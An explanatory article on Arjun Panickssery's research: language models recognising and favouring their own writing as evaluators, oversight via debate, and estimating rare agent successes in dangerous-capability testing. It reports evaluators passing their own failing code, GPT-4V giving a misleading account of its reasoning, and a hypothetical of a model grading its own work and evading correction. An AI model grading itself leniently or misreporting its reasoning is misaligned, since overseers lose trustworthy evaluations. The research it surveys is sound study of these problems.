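# Arjun Panickssery: career and research on AI evaluation

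## Who is Arjun Panickssery, and how did he enter AI safety research?

Arjun Panickssery is an AI safety researcher who works on evaluation, which covers how to find out what AI systems can do and how far to trust the tests. His best-known paper, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), found that large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text in reply to a prompt, can often recognize their own writing and tend to grade it above other writing. The paper appeared that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He has also worked on measuring AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them take a series of actions such as running code. Another of his topics is debate, an oversight method in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one.

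Panickssery did his early research through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Neither his papers nor the MATS site's entries for them list his education or current job.

### Tests with and without an answer key

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. The simplest kind has an answer key. *REBUS* (Gritsevskiy, Panickssery and colleagues, January 2024), one of Panickssery's first papers, is of this kind. It tests models that accept both images and text on 333 rebuses, picture puzzles that spell out a word or a name. For example, a picture of a forest followed by a bowl of gumbo minus the letter O gives "forest gumb", and the answer is the film *Forrest Gump*. Andrew Gritsevskiy of the research organisation Cavendish Labs led the project, and Panickssery was second author.

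OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest model in the first round, solved 24% of the REBUS puzzles. GPT-4o, which the group added in a later revision, solved 41.7%, but each model solved only two of the 28 hardest. Seven people with internet access and five minutes per puzzle solved 82% between them. Almost 28% of the puzzles ask for a town in Massachusetts, a favourite topic of one of the authors, so REBUS scores partly reflect knowledge of that state's geography.

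The test still required some judgement, even with an answer key. When a model ignored the format for final answers, the authors recorded their best guess at its answer. When the standard prompt gave bad results, they tried others and reported the best. They also asked four models to state their confidence in each answer, and graded the replies with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) across all the puzzles, so lower is better. GPT-4o did best, with 0.242, but it would have scored 0.243 by stating its overall success rate, 41.7%, as its confidence on every puzzle.

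A model can also give a right answer with a false account of how it reached it. One puzzle showed the actress Sharon Stone beside the text "-6.35kg". That weight is about one stone in British units, so the answer was Sharon, a town in Massachusetts. GPT-4V declined to name the woman on privacy grounds, then supposed that she had a common first name, "such as 'Sharon'", and subtracted the stone. The answer matches the key and is marked correct, so only someone who reads the whole reply will see the problem.

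Most tasks people give language models, such as summarizing a news article, have no single right answer. People can compare two summaries and say which is better, but they are slow and expensive, so developers hand much of the grading to another language model, called an LLM evaluator. Developers may show the evaluator two texts and ask which is better, to which it replies "1" or "2", or show it one text and ask for a score, say from one to five. In both cases the model computes a probability for each possible reply, and researchers can use those probabilities instead of the reply itself. For example, if a model gives a 60% probability to a score of 4 and 40% to a score of 5, the text scores 4.4.

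LLM evaluators agree with human judges often enough to be useful, but they make some crude errors. Panickssery and colleagues showed three models pairs of summaries in both orders. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% of the time and Llama 2, a model from Meta, 89% of the time, which means Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position. Researchers can easily correct for this order bias by asking in both orders and averaging the results. It is harder to correct for self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above other text that human judges consider equally good. Swapping the order does not expose self-preference, and the model's own text might deserve a high score.

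### Why a biased grader matters for safety

In public rankings, self-preference inflates the score of a model that resembles the evaluator. AI safety researchers have a larger worry, because developers also use LLM evaluators to train models, and those models learn the evaluators' mistakes. In reward modelling, developers train one model to predict which answers people would prefer, then train a second model to score highly with the first. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and compares answers using a written list of principles, and its judgements become training material.

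Panickssery and colleagues argued that a reward model that favors text like its own gives weaker supervision, and that the bias can grow when a model trains on its own feedback. In their worst case, the same LLM does the work and grades it. The model could then ignore the feedback and pursue a mistaken version of the goal that both copies share, and people reading the exchange might notice nothing wrong. This argument is about what could happen, and the experiments, which used summaries of news articles, did not test it.

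Researchers can use fine-tuning to raise or lower a model's abilities, which helps them find out where a bias comes from. An LLM's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training it on a great deal of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of examples. For each example, the software computes a penalty, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right answer, is about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if it split the probability evenly between two options, and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

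In the self-preference study, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify which of two summaries the model had written, answering "1" or "2". They drew their examples from 500 news articles and measured how self-preference changed with self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from text by others. The work did not require the resources of a large laboratory, since OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 as an online service and the Llama 2 model was the seven-billion-parameter version, the smallest of its family.

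### MATS and the work of 2024

The MATS site's entry for Panickssery, Bowman and Feng describes a programme that connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), governance and security. As of late 2026, each cohort spends 12 weeks in Berkeley, California, and some members then continue for another six to twelve months in London. The length and extensions may have differed for the 2024 cohorts. The site now lists Panickssery as a "MATS Fellow", whereas Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which came out of the Summer 2024 cohort, calls its outside participants "scholars", the word in the programme's name.

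Panickssery wrote the self-preference paper in MATS 5.0, the program's fifth cohort, with mentorship from the NYU Alignment Research Group at New York University. The credit names no individual mentor. His two co-authors were Samuel Bowman, who had posts at NYU and Anthropic, and Shi Feng of NYU, who was the contact for the paper. The April 2024 preprint and *REBUS* both list Panickssery's affiliation as "MATS".

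The acknowledgements give some idea of how a newcomer can run experiments like these. Eric and Wendy Schmidt and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded Bowman, while NYU's computing centre and Google Cloud contributed in-kind support. Panickssery and colleagues did part of the computing on Delta, an academic supercomputing system, using the same numbered allocation as Gritsevskiy and colleagues.

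He returned for the Summer 2024 cohort, this time supervised by Marius Hobbhahn and Jérémy Scheurer of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, particularly deception. The project's larger aim was to find trends that would let researchers predict the performance of future agents, for instance from the amount of computing used to train them. Such trends depend on accurate measurements, so the group first checked two methods that Google DeepMind researchers had proposed for estimating how often an agent succeeds at a very hard task. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, fidgetsinner and colleagues, 2024; fidgetsinner is a username) presented early results on 22 July 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The formal paper, *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*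 (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024), followed in September. It concluded that both methods tend to underestimate the success rate, and a workshop at NeurIPS 2024 accepted it.

That paper lists Axel Højmark, Govind Pimpale and Panickssery as "Independent" and only Hobbhahn and Scheurer as "Apollo Research". The MATS entry for Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues names the same three independent researchers as its fellows. Panickssery therefore collaborated with Apollo's staff, but nothing here indicates that he was one of them. He is third author, and a note credits Højmark and Pimpale with equal contributions.

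The debate work dates from the same summer. On 6 August 2024, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and JacksonKaunismaa (2024) reported trials of debate using models without further training, in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. The post thanks MATS and SPAR for support. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time programme in which newcomers work remotely on a project under a more experienced researcher. The credit line does not link individual authors to either programme, so it is unclear from the post whether Panickssery was a mentor or a participant in SPAR.

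In April 2025, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, Jackson Kaunismaa and Panickssery wrote another paper together, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. It addressed the wider problem of how people can give useful feedback to AI systems more capable than themselves, for which debate is one proposed solution. They argued that earlier experiments on debate do not carry over to rival methods, and proposed a common test for all of them. Pallavi Sudhir was listed at the University of Warwick and Kaunismaa at MATS. Panickssery's affiliation had changed to "ZemblaAI", the most recent one on these papers.

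### Public writing

Panickssery also writes a Substack newsletter. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists 41 issues, including pieces on prose style, population history, American politics and college admissions. In one essay, which drew a published reply, he works alone on an empirical question unrelated to AI.

In *Why Have Sentence Lengths Decreased?*, Panickssery reports that sentences averaged 49 words in Chaucer, 42 in Jane Austen, 20 in Dickens and 12 in the Harry Potter books. The decline started centuries before radio or the telegraph, so neither could have started it. He also considers whether wider literacy might have brought in weaker readers who wanted simpler prose, but sentences kept getting shorter through the twentieth century, after nearly everyone in England and America could read. Another theory is that writers once wrote for listeners and now write for silent readers.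 Panickssery doubts that this change would shorten sentences, because speech is more complex than people suppose. He measured about 20 words per sentence in transcripts of interviews with the fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson, compared with nine in Sanderson's *Stormlight Archive* novels.

His own answer is that short sentences are easier to read, and that writers who used them won out as more people read more often. Part of his support for this is weak. He uses the Flesch-Kincaid score, a standard measure of reading difficulty that also serves as a control in his self-preference experiments. The score is a weighted sum of words per sentence and syllables per word, so it can't be evidence that long sentences are harder to read, because it already counts them as harder. His argument therefore depends on the studies he also cites of how quickly people understand what they read, and on whether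 those effects are big enough to change writers' habits over several centuries.

*The triumph of logical English* (*Works in Progress*, 2025), which mentions Panickssery, accepts that English prose has become much easier to read but argues that shorter sentences had little to do with it.

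## What did he find about language models judging their own writing?

Panickssery and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model favours its own writing because it recognizes the text as its own. A model might instead score a certain style highly and also write in that style, so it would favour its own text even if it could not identify it. They used "self" only to mean that the same model had produced the text, and did not claim that a model has any notion of itself.

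### How the tests worked

The group took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which pair each article with a human-written summary. XSUM summaries are one sentence, and CNN/DailyMail summaries are a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote summaries in the same formats, and the researchers adjusted their punctuation and capitalization to match the human summaries.

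In the pairwise test, a model saw an article with two unlabelled summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and a separate prompt asked which it preferred. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, divided by the total probability it gave to both. To correct for order bias, the researchers asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the scores. A score of 0.5 means the model could not tell the summaries apart, or had no preference.

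In the individual test, the model saw one summary at a time. It either answered yes or no to whether it had written the summary, or rated it from one to five. To put these answers on the same scale, the researchers divided the model's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for its own and the other summary. If GPT-4 rates its own summary 3 and another model's 2, its preference for its own is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. This brings the results closer to 0.5, since even a 5 against a 1 gives only 0.83.

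### What the models did before any training

GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with 73.5% accuracy. The other two models scored close to chance, averaging between 0.48 and 0.54. Human summaries were the easiest for all three models to tell from their own. In the individual test, GPT-4 almost always answered that it had not written a summary, even when it had, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 usually answered that they had, regardless of who wrote it.

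GPT-4 also had the strongest preference for its own work, scoring 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 scored 0.582 on XSUM but only 0.431 on CNN/DailyMail, where it tended to prefer other summaries to its own. Llama 2 scored close to 0.5 on both. Most of the evidence that models favour their own summaries therefore comes from GPT-4.

GPT-4 might have preferred its own summaries simply because they were the best. Panickssery and colleagues addressed this possibility only indirectly in the first version of the paper. When two models judged the same pairs, their preference scores for their own work added up to more than 1, so they could not both be right about every pair. For the conference version, the researchers hired 20 people with humanities degrees, who made 900 judgements on 300 pairs of summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time,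 GPT-4's to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time.

Those margins are much smaller than GPT-4's preference for its own summaries, which suggests that some of the preference was not due to quality. The comparison is rough, though, because the annotators compared only the models' summaries, while the overall scores also include comparisons with human-written ones, where all three models favoured themselves most. A judge that reliably detects small differences in quality would also give more lopsided results than annotators who often miss them.

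### Does recognition cause the preference?

To find out, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries of 500 articles from one collection, then tested recognition and preference on that collection's remaining 500 articles and on the other collection. They also trained copies on unrelated tasks: picking the longer summary, picking the one with more vowels, picking the more readable one, always answering "1", and answering at random. The table gives some of the average pairwise scores for GPT-3.5.

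| Training | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Own summaries, XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| Own summaries, CNN/DailyMail | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length, CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count, CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

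The better the models recognized their own writing, the more they preferred it, and the relationship was roughly linear. The effects of training on one collection carried over to the other. Copies trained on unrelated tasks showed the same relationship, which Panickssery and colleagues took as a sign that the link was not a side effect of the recognition training.

The unrelated tasks also suggest a more mundane explanation. The questions about authorship, preference and length all present two summaries and require the answer "1" or "2". A model trained to pick the longer summary may keep picking it regardless of the question, which would explain why its recognition and preference scores are almost the same (0.169 and 0.188). Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary may still be identifying its own work when the prompt asks which summary it prefers.

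The one-to-five ratings are some evidence against this, because they use a different format. After GPT-3.5 was trained on XSUM to recognize its own summaries, its preference for them over human ones rose from 0.528 to 0.753. Its preference for them over other models' summaries rose much less, for example from 0.503 to 0.581 against Llama 2. Training on readability also raised the preference over human summaries, to 0.617.

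The Llama 2 results are less reliable. Panickssery and colleagues write that both models reached over 90% accuracy after training on 500 examples, but Llama 2's average recognition scores after that training range from 0.454 to 0.793. These scores measure average confidence, which can be lower than accuracy. For example, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60% is 100% accurate but scores 0.6. But accuracy based on counts of right and wrong answers is also below 90%. In Llama 2's best result, it was right in both orders for 65.4% of pairs and wrong in both for 8.4%, and its choice changed with the order for the other 26.2%. Excluding the pairs where its choice changed, it was right 89% of the time.

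Some of the Llama 2 averages also conflict with the paper's method. One copy, trained to answer "1" every time, reversed its choice on 97.6% of CNN/DailyMail pairs. On a reversed pair, one of the two scores is at most 0.5 and the other at most 1, so their average cannot exceed 0.75, yet the paper lists an overall average of 0.949 for this copy. The GPT-3.5 scores don't have this problem, so the causal argument depends mainly on them.

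A model might also take a summary for its own because it looks good, which would reverse cause and effect. To test this, the researchers had models compare summaries written before and after fine-tuning, excluding training runs that had ruined the writing. The average preference for the newer summaries was 0.46, so the training had not made the models better writers. But a model could still treat quality as a clue to authorship. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on what models can detect about their own processing, cites a similar finding by Davidson and colleagues. With different prompts, models picked the answer they thought best, whoever had written it.

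In the last test, which needed no training, the researchers labelled each summary with its author, correctly in one version and with the names swapped in the other. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, so it mostly chose whichever summary had its name on it. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. But on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's preference fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's barely changed on either dataset. Authorship labels can therefore sway GPT-4, but its strongest preference, on CNN/DailyMail, came from something in the text itself.

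Panickssery and colleagues call their findings "initial evidence". They ran no significance tests, covered only news summaries, and thought that proving a causal link would require tools that did not yet exist for examining a model's internal workings.

### Bias or fair judgement?

They also said they had not fully controlled for the quality of the summaries. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), including Panickssery's co-author Shi Feng, avoided this problem in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using maths, factual questions and code, where researchers can check the answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The stronger models favoured themselves more, but mostly because their answers were right. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct about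 97% of the time. When only the rival's answer was right, which was less common, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Even that 86% might reflect poor judgement rather than favouritism. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be bad at judging solutions to it, and so be misled by any model's mistake, not only its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by rerunning four earlier experiments, including the one on news summaries. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. They measured self-preference as *s* − *s*′, where *s* is the probability the judge gives to its own worse answer and *s*′, the baseline, is the probability it gives to the replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of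 the self-preference measured by the earlier methods.

On the news summaries, GPT-4 did not favor its own writing on this measure. It gave its own weaker CNN/DailyMail summaries an average probability of 49%, which was 18 percentage points less than it gave other models' weaker summaries. The gap on XSUM was 23 points, and GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

This is the most serious challenge to the 2024 result, but the rerun has weaknesses too. It used only 59 to 173 cases for each model and collection, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their summaries may have been judged worse than the rival's but still been better than GPT-4's, in which case GPT-4 was right to rate them higher. Roytburg and colleagues checked their matching across all the experiments and found the replacement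 models about as strong as the judges overall. They did not repeat the fine-tuning, so they did not test the straight-line link between recognition and preference.

Some self-preference remained on other tasks. On maths, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave to other models' wrong answers. On a general-knowledge test, the gap for Llama 3.3 70B was 23 points.

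### Familiar text as a rival explanation

A judge might also favour text that it can predict well, whoever wrote it. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is *e* raised to the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each successive word or part of a word. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 in 20 would have a perplexity of 20. Models usually have lower perplexity on their own text than on other text, so a preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference.

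Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two models' replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Most of the six judges tested for familiarity gave low-perplexity text higher marks than people did. For four of the six, whether the judge had written the text made little difference once perplexity was the same. But Wataoka and colleagues could not get perplexity figures for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so familiarity may explain the smaller biases of the older, weaker models but not GPT-4's.

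Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that familiarity was not enough to explain self-preference. Their 12 judges, including GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models, checked each text against a list of yes-or-no requirements instead of choosing between texts. On a set of coding problems, the requirements were tests that the code had to pass, so the right verdicts were known. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. This may be partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to see, but among programs that were similarly hard to judge, the ratio was still usually between 7 and 15. Ten of the other 11 judges had ratios of 2.2 or less.

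Pombal and colleagues then examined the quarter of outputs most familiar to each of the nine judges for which this was possible. On the coding problems, the judges were still 1.48 times as likely to accept their own failed answers as other models'. Recognition was associated with a larger difference. The ratio was 1.88 when a judge labeled the code as its own and 0.72 when it labeled the code as not its own. This agrees with Panickssery's result, though the task is different and the models are newer. The finding is only a correlation, since a judge may label code as its own because it rates the code highly.

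### Whether newer models recognize themselves

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write essays, stories and technical explanations. Each model then read texts by all ten and said whether it had written each one. Always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time, but the models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500. When they had to name the author from a list of the ten, they did about as well as chance. For the longer texts, they named a GPT or Claude model in 97.7% of their answers, and in their written reasoning they often linked good writing with those families.

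These results are consistent with the 2024 pairwise scores. Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time, and in Panickssery's version of that test GPT-4 also said it had written almost none of the texts. The 73.5% score came from a much easier test, which put two summaries of the same article side by side. The results do mean that recognition depends heavily on how researchers ask, and they are another example of models guessing the author from a text's apparent quality.

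A model may also hold information about authorship that its answers do not reveal. *LLM Self-Recognition*, a June 2026 paper, measured models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads. These clearly separated a model's own news summaries from human ones, although human summaries were also the easiest to tell from a model's own in the 2024 study. *From Implicit to Explicit*, an August 2025 paper, describes experiments by Ackerman and colleagues on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They found a pattern in its activations that they could adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. Panickssery and colleagues lacked such a tool. Researchers could use it to switch recognition on and off and see whether the model's preference for its own writing changes too, without training the model on a new task.

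### Disguising the author

Biased graders could weaken the oversight of AI systems. Panickssery and colleagues therefore wanted evaluators to routinely hide who wrote each text if later work found self-preference to be as common as order bias. They also suggested rewording a model's text to test whether the model still preferred it when it could no longer recognize the writing as its own.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, ran that experiment. Five models answered questions about long passages and then judged pairs of answers, of which only one was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognizing it correlated with preferring it (0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges recognized their own answers less often, and chose their own wrong answers less often. The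 same edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answers, and human raters found the edited versions just as good, so worse writing did not cause the change.

This is better evidence of cause than the fine-tuning, because the judge stays the same and only the clues to authorship change. Of the 2024 findings, the link between recognition and preference has therefore held up best, while the claim that models unfairly favour their own news summaries has held up worst. Even the link may matter for fewer models than it seemed to, since Roytburg and colleagues also reran Mahbub and Feng's design with three judges, and only one still favoured itself after their correction.

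Mahbub and Feng went further and had the judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own words, so that both answers had the same style. Self-preference grew, although they had expected it to shrink again. With no difference in style, the judge chose the answer that matched its own assessment of what was correct, which was usually the one it had written. Rewording cannot remove that preference, because a judge has to rely on its own assessment.

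Other remedies have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found this benefit inconsistent, and Pombal and colleagues saw none when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A majority vote among judges from five model families worked better, cutting the bias towards GPT-5's code on the coding problems from 20 times to about four times. Some bias remained, partly because the judges often made the same mistakes.

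## What did his work with Apollo Research staff show about measuring AI agents?

Panickssery's summer 2024 project with Apollo Research staff dealt with agents that succeed too rarely for ordinary testing to measure. Suppose an agent completes a dangerous task once in 10,000 attempts. Testers who run it 100 times have a 99% chance of seeing only failures, and they would need about a million runs to estimate the rate to within about 10%. A single run can take hours, so that many runs are rarely practical. But a rare success could do great harm if many people use the agent, or if it can keep trying.

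Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around the problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which tested models for skills such as deception, hacking and spreading copies of themselves. Both methods estimate an agent's solve rate, the probability that it completes a task in one attempt. Højmark and colleagues, including Panickssery, checked the estimates on tasks that agents solve often enough for the solve rate to be measured directly.

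### Splitting a task into milestones

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step as if it had already done the earlier ones, measure how often it completes that step, and multiply the rates to get the solve rate for the whole task. If an agent completes each of two steps one time in 20, its solve rate is 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400.

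If testers ran this whole task 100 times, about 95 runs would fail at the first step and provide no information about the second. The chance that no run would succeed, making the estimate zero, is 78%. Running 100 trials of each step instead reduces that chance to about 1% and makes the variance, a measure of how widely the estimates scatter, about 9.5 times lower. In the group's simulations, most of the gain came from the first few milestones, and eight worked nearly as well as 16.

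The group treated the two designs as requiring equal work because each step is only part of the task. But if testers can stop a run as soon as it fails, 100 full runs involve only about 105 step attempts, compared with 200 for the milestone method. With the same number of step attempts, the milestone method's variance would still be about five times lower. Højmark and colleagues also proved that splitting a task into independent steps never increases the variance. Their proof uses a formula that omits some small terms, but the result also holds with the full formula.

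### Using an expert's judgement

For steps the agent never completed, Phuong and colleagues used a method called expert best-of-N. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes several possible continuations, and software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress, and the agent continues from there. A pick further down the list means the agent received more help, so it lowers the estimate more. Picking the continuation at position *i* multiplies the estimate by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third.

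The flaw is that even a trivial step halves the estimate. If a task has eight steps and the agent always gets them right, the estimate is 1/256, or 0.4%, when the true solve rate is 100%. The correct factor comes from importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. Researchers sample from a process that makes a rare event more common, then multiply each result by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under the original process and *q* is its probability under the substitute. When almost every continuation makes progress, the expert changes very little, so the factor should be close to 1.

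Højmark and colleagues argued that no formula could turn the expert's choices into a reliable solve rate. Adding enough trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task could make its score match that of a hard task, although the agent would still solve the easy one far more often. Correcting for the number of steps would not completely fix this, because when an expert picks the first of 16 continuations, it may be the only useful one or all 16 may be useful.

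In the forum version of the work, the group proposed the Expert Completion Ratio as an alternative. At each step, the expert counts how many of the continuations make progress, then continues from the best one. If three of ten make progress, the success rate for that step is about 0.3, and multiplying the rates for all the steps gives the estimate. A trivial step barely lowers the estimate because its success rate is close to 1.

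The group pointed out two doubtful assumptions behind the estimate. The first is that the continuations the expert rejects would never have led to a solution. This makes the estimate too low for agents that can recover from mistakes, and newer models are better at recovering. The second is that all useful continuations offer the same chances later on. Since the expert always continues from the best one, this could make the estimate too high.

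### Results on ten tasks

The group tested the methods on ten short tasks, such as debugging a program, working out who failed to give a Secret Santa present, and following a trail of puzzles through folders. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. The group ran each task from start to finish 100 times, and each milestone 100 times. The two methods that need an expert had only three runs per task.

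They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to answer correctly at every milestone, in order. The other method counted only the final answer, which is closer to what matters in practice.

| Task | Solve rate, strict | Solve rate, final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent_script | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
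| debugging_program | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.364 | 0.050 | 0.298 |
| marathon_pace | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.176 | 0.000 | 0.082 |
| collatz_sequence | 0.720 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.138 | 0.648 |
| secret_santa | 0.380 | 0.480 | 0.317 | 0.017 | 0.364 |
| scavenger_hunt | 0.460 | 0.790 | 0.392 | 0.004 | 0.367 |
| food_sales | 0.730 | 0.950 | 0.769 | 0.055 | 0.696 |
| fibonacci_square | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.248 | 0.017 | 0.366 |
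| freon_volume | 0.580 | 0.910 | 0.556 | 0.002 | 0.239 |
| double_then_double | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.004 | 0.984 |

The milestone estimates fitted the strict results well, with only one solve rate outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low for all ten tasks, and seven solve rates were outside their intervals. On freon_volume, a calculation about refrigerant quantities, the method estimated a solve rate of 0.556, but the actual rate was 0.910.

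Two of those seven were close. The interval for collatz_sequence ended at 0.753, just below the measured 0.760, and the one for marathon_pace ended at 0.232, compared with 0.250. A rate measured over 100 runs can easily be off by four percentage points, which could explain both misses. The gaps for scavenger_hunt, food_sales and freon_volume are far too large for that.

The estimates were too low because agents found solutions that the milestones did not allow for. On one maths problem, the group expected the model to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour. In another task, a step had only 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the previous step could still guess correctly one time in 12. One of DeepMind's own tasks required the agent to sign up for an online data service before installing software, though either order would have worked. The method is better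 suited to a task like setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, in that order.

The one miss under strict grading, agent_script, had a different cause. Only seven of 100 trials passed its first milestone, all with poor solutions, and the agent did badly when it continued from them, which gave an estimate of 0.1%. When the group started the second step from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured solve rate of 1% came from a single success in 100 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so either estimate could be the closer one.

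Expert best-of-N did much worse. In double_then_double, the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, almost exactly the 1/256 expected from eight trivial steps. The group left failed runs out of this method's averages, which can only have raised the estimates, but they were still too low on every task.

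The Expert Completion Ratio's estimates differed from the final-answer solve rates by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for milestones and 55 for expert best-of-N. Its advantage is that nobody has to define the steps beforehand. The formal paper does not include the ratio.

All these methods are meant to measure rare successes, but the agents solved nine of the ten tasks at least a quarter of the time. The group had hoped for a method that could reliably estimate rates as low as one in ten million, and said testing on harder tasks would have cost too much. In the forum version, they advised against using any of the methods except running the whole task repeatedly for critical decisions. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can make a risky agent look safe.

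### Later work on forecasting and rare behaviour

Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn wrote Apollo Research's February 2025 forecasting paper without Panickssery. In it, they pursued the project's larger aim of predicting what future agents will be able to do, but they predicted scores on whole benchmarks instead of the chance of a rare success. They used a model's release date to predict its rating from human votes, then used that rating to predict its score. For January 2026, they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and that agents with simple supporting software would solve 54%.

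Testers can also underestimate a model because of its supporting software. When both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the group's simple agent solved about 33% of these problems, while the best public agent solved 62.2%. If testers run only the weaker agent, no statistical method can correct the underestimate.

Højmark and colleagues had suggested borrowing methods for rare events from other fields, and researchers have since done this for language models, though mostly for replies to prompts rather than agents' long tasks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling. They adjusted a model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then multiplied each result by the correct factor, *p*/*q*. They could calculate this factor because both versions of the model assign a probability to every reply, which is not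 possible for a human expert's choices. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Their tests also show that trying each request only once can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable next word. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

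Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by changing the model's weights, but only on small models and for events that are easy to check. The factor for a long text is the product of the factors for all its words, so small discrepancies build up and make the estimates unstable. This would be a serious problem for an agent that writes many thousands of words.

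*Subset simulation*, which is closely related to the milestone method, multiplies together the probabilities of passing each of a series of rising thresholds. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to the severity of a model's replies. Score thresholds avoid the main source of bias in the milestone method, which was forcing the model to follow a particular route. Using them for an agent, though, would require a score that rises as the agent gets closer to finishing its task, and many tasks have no obvious score of this kind.

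### How evaluators measure agents now

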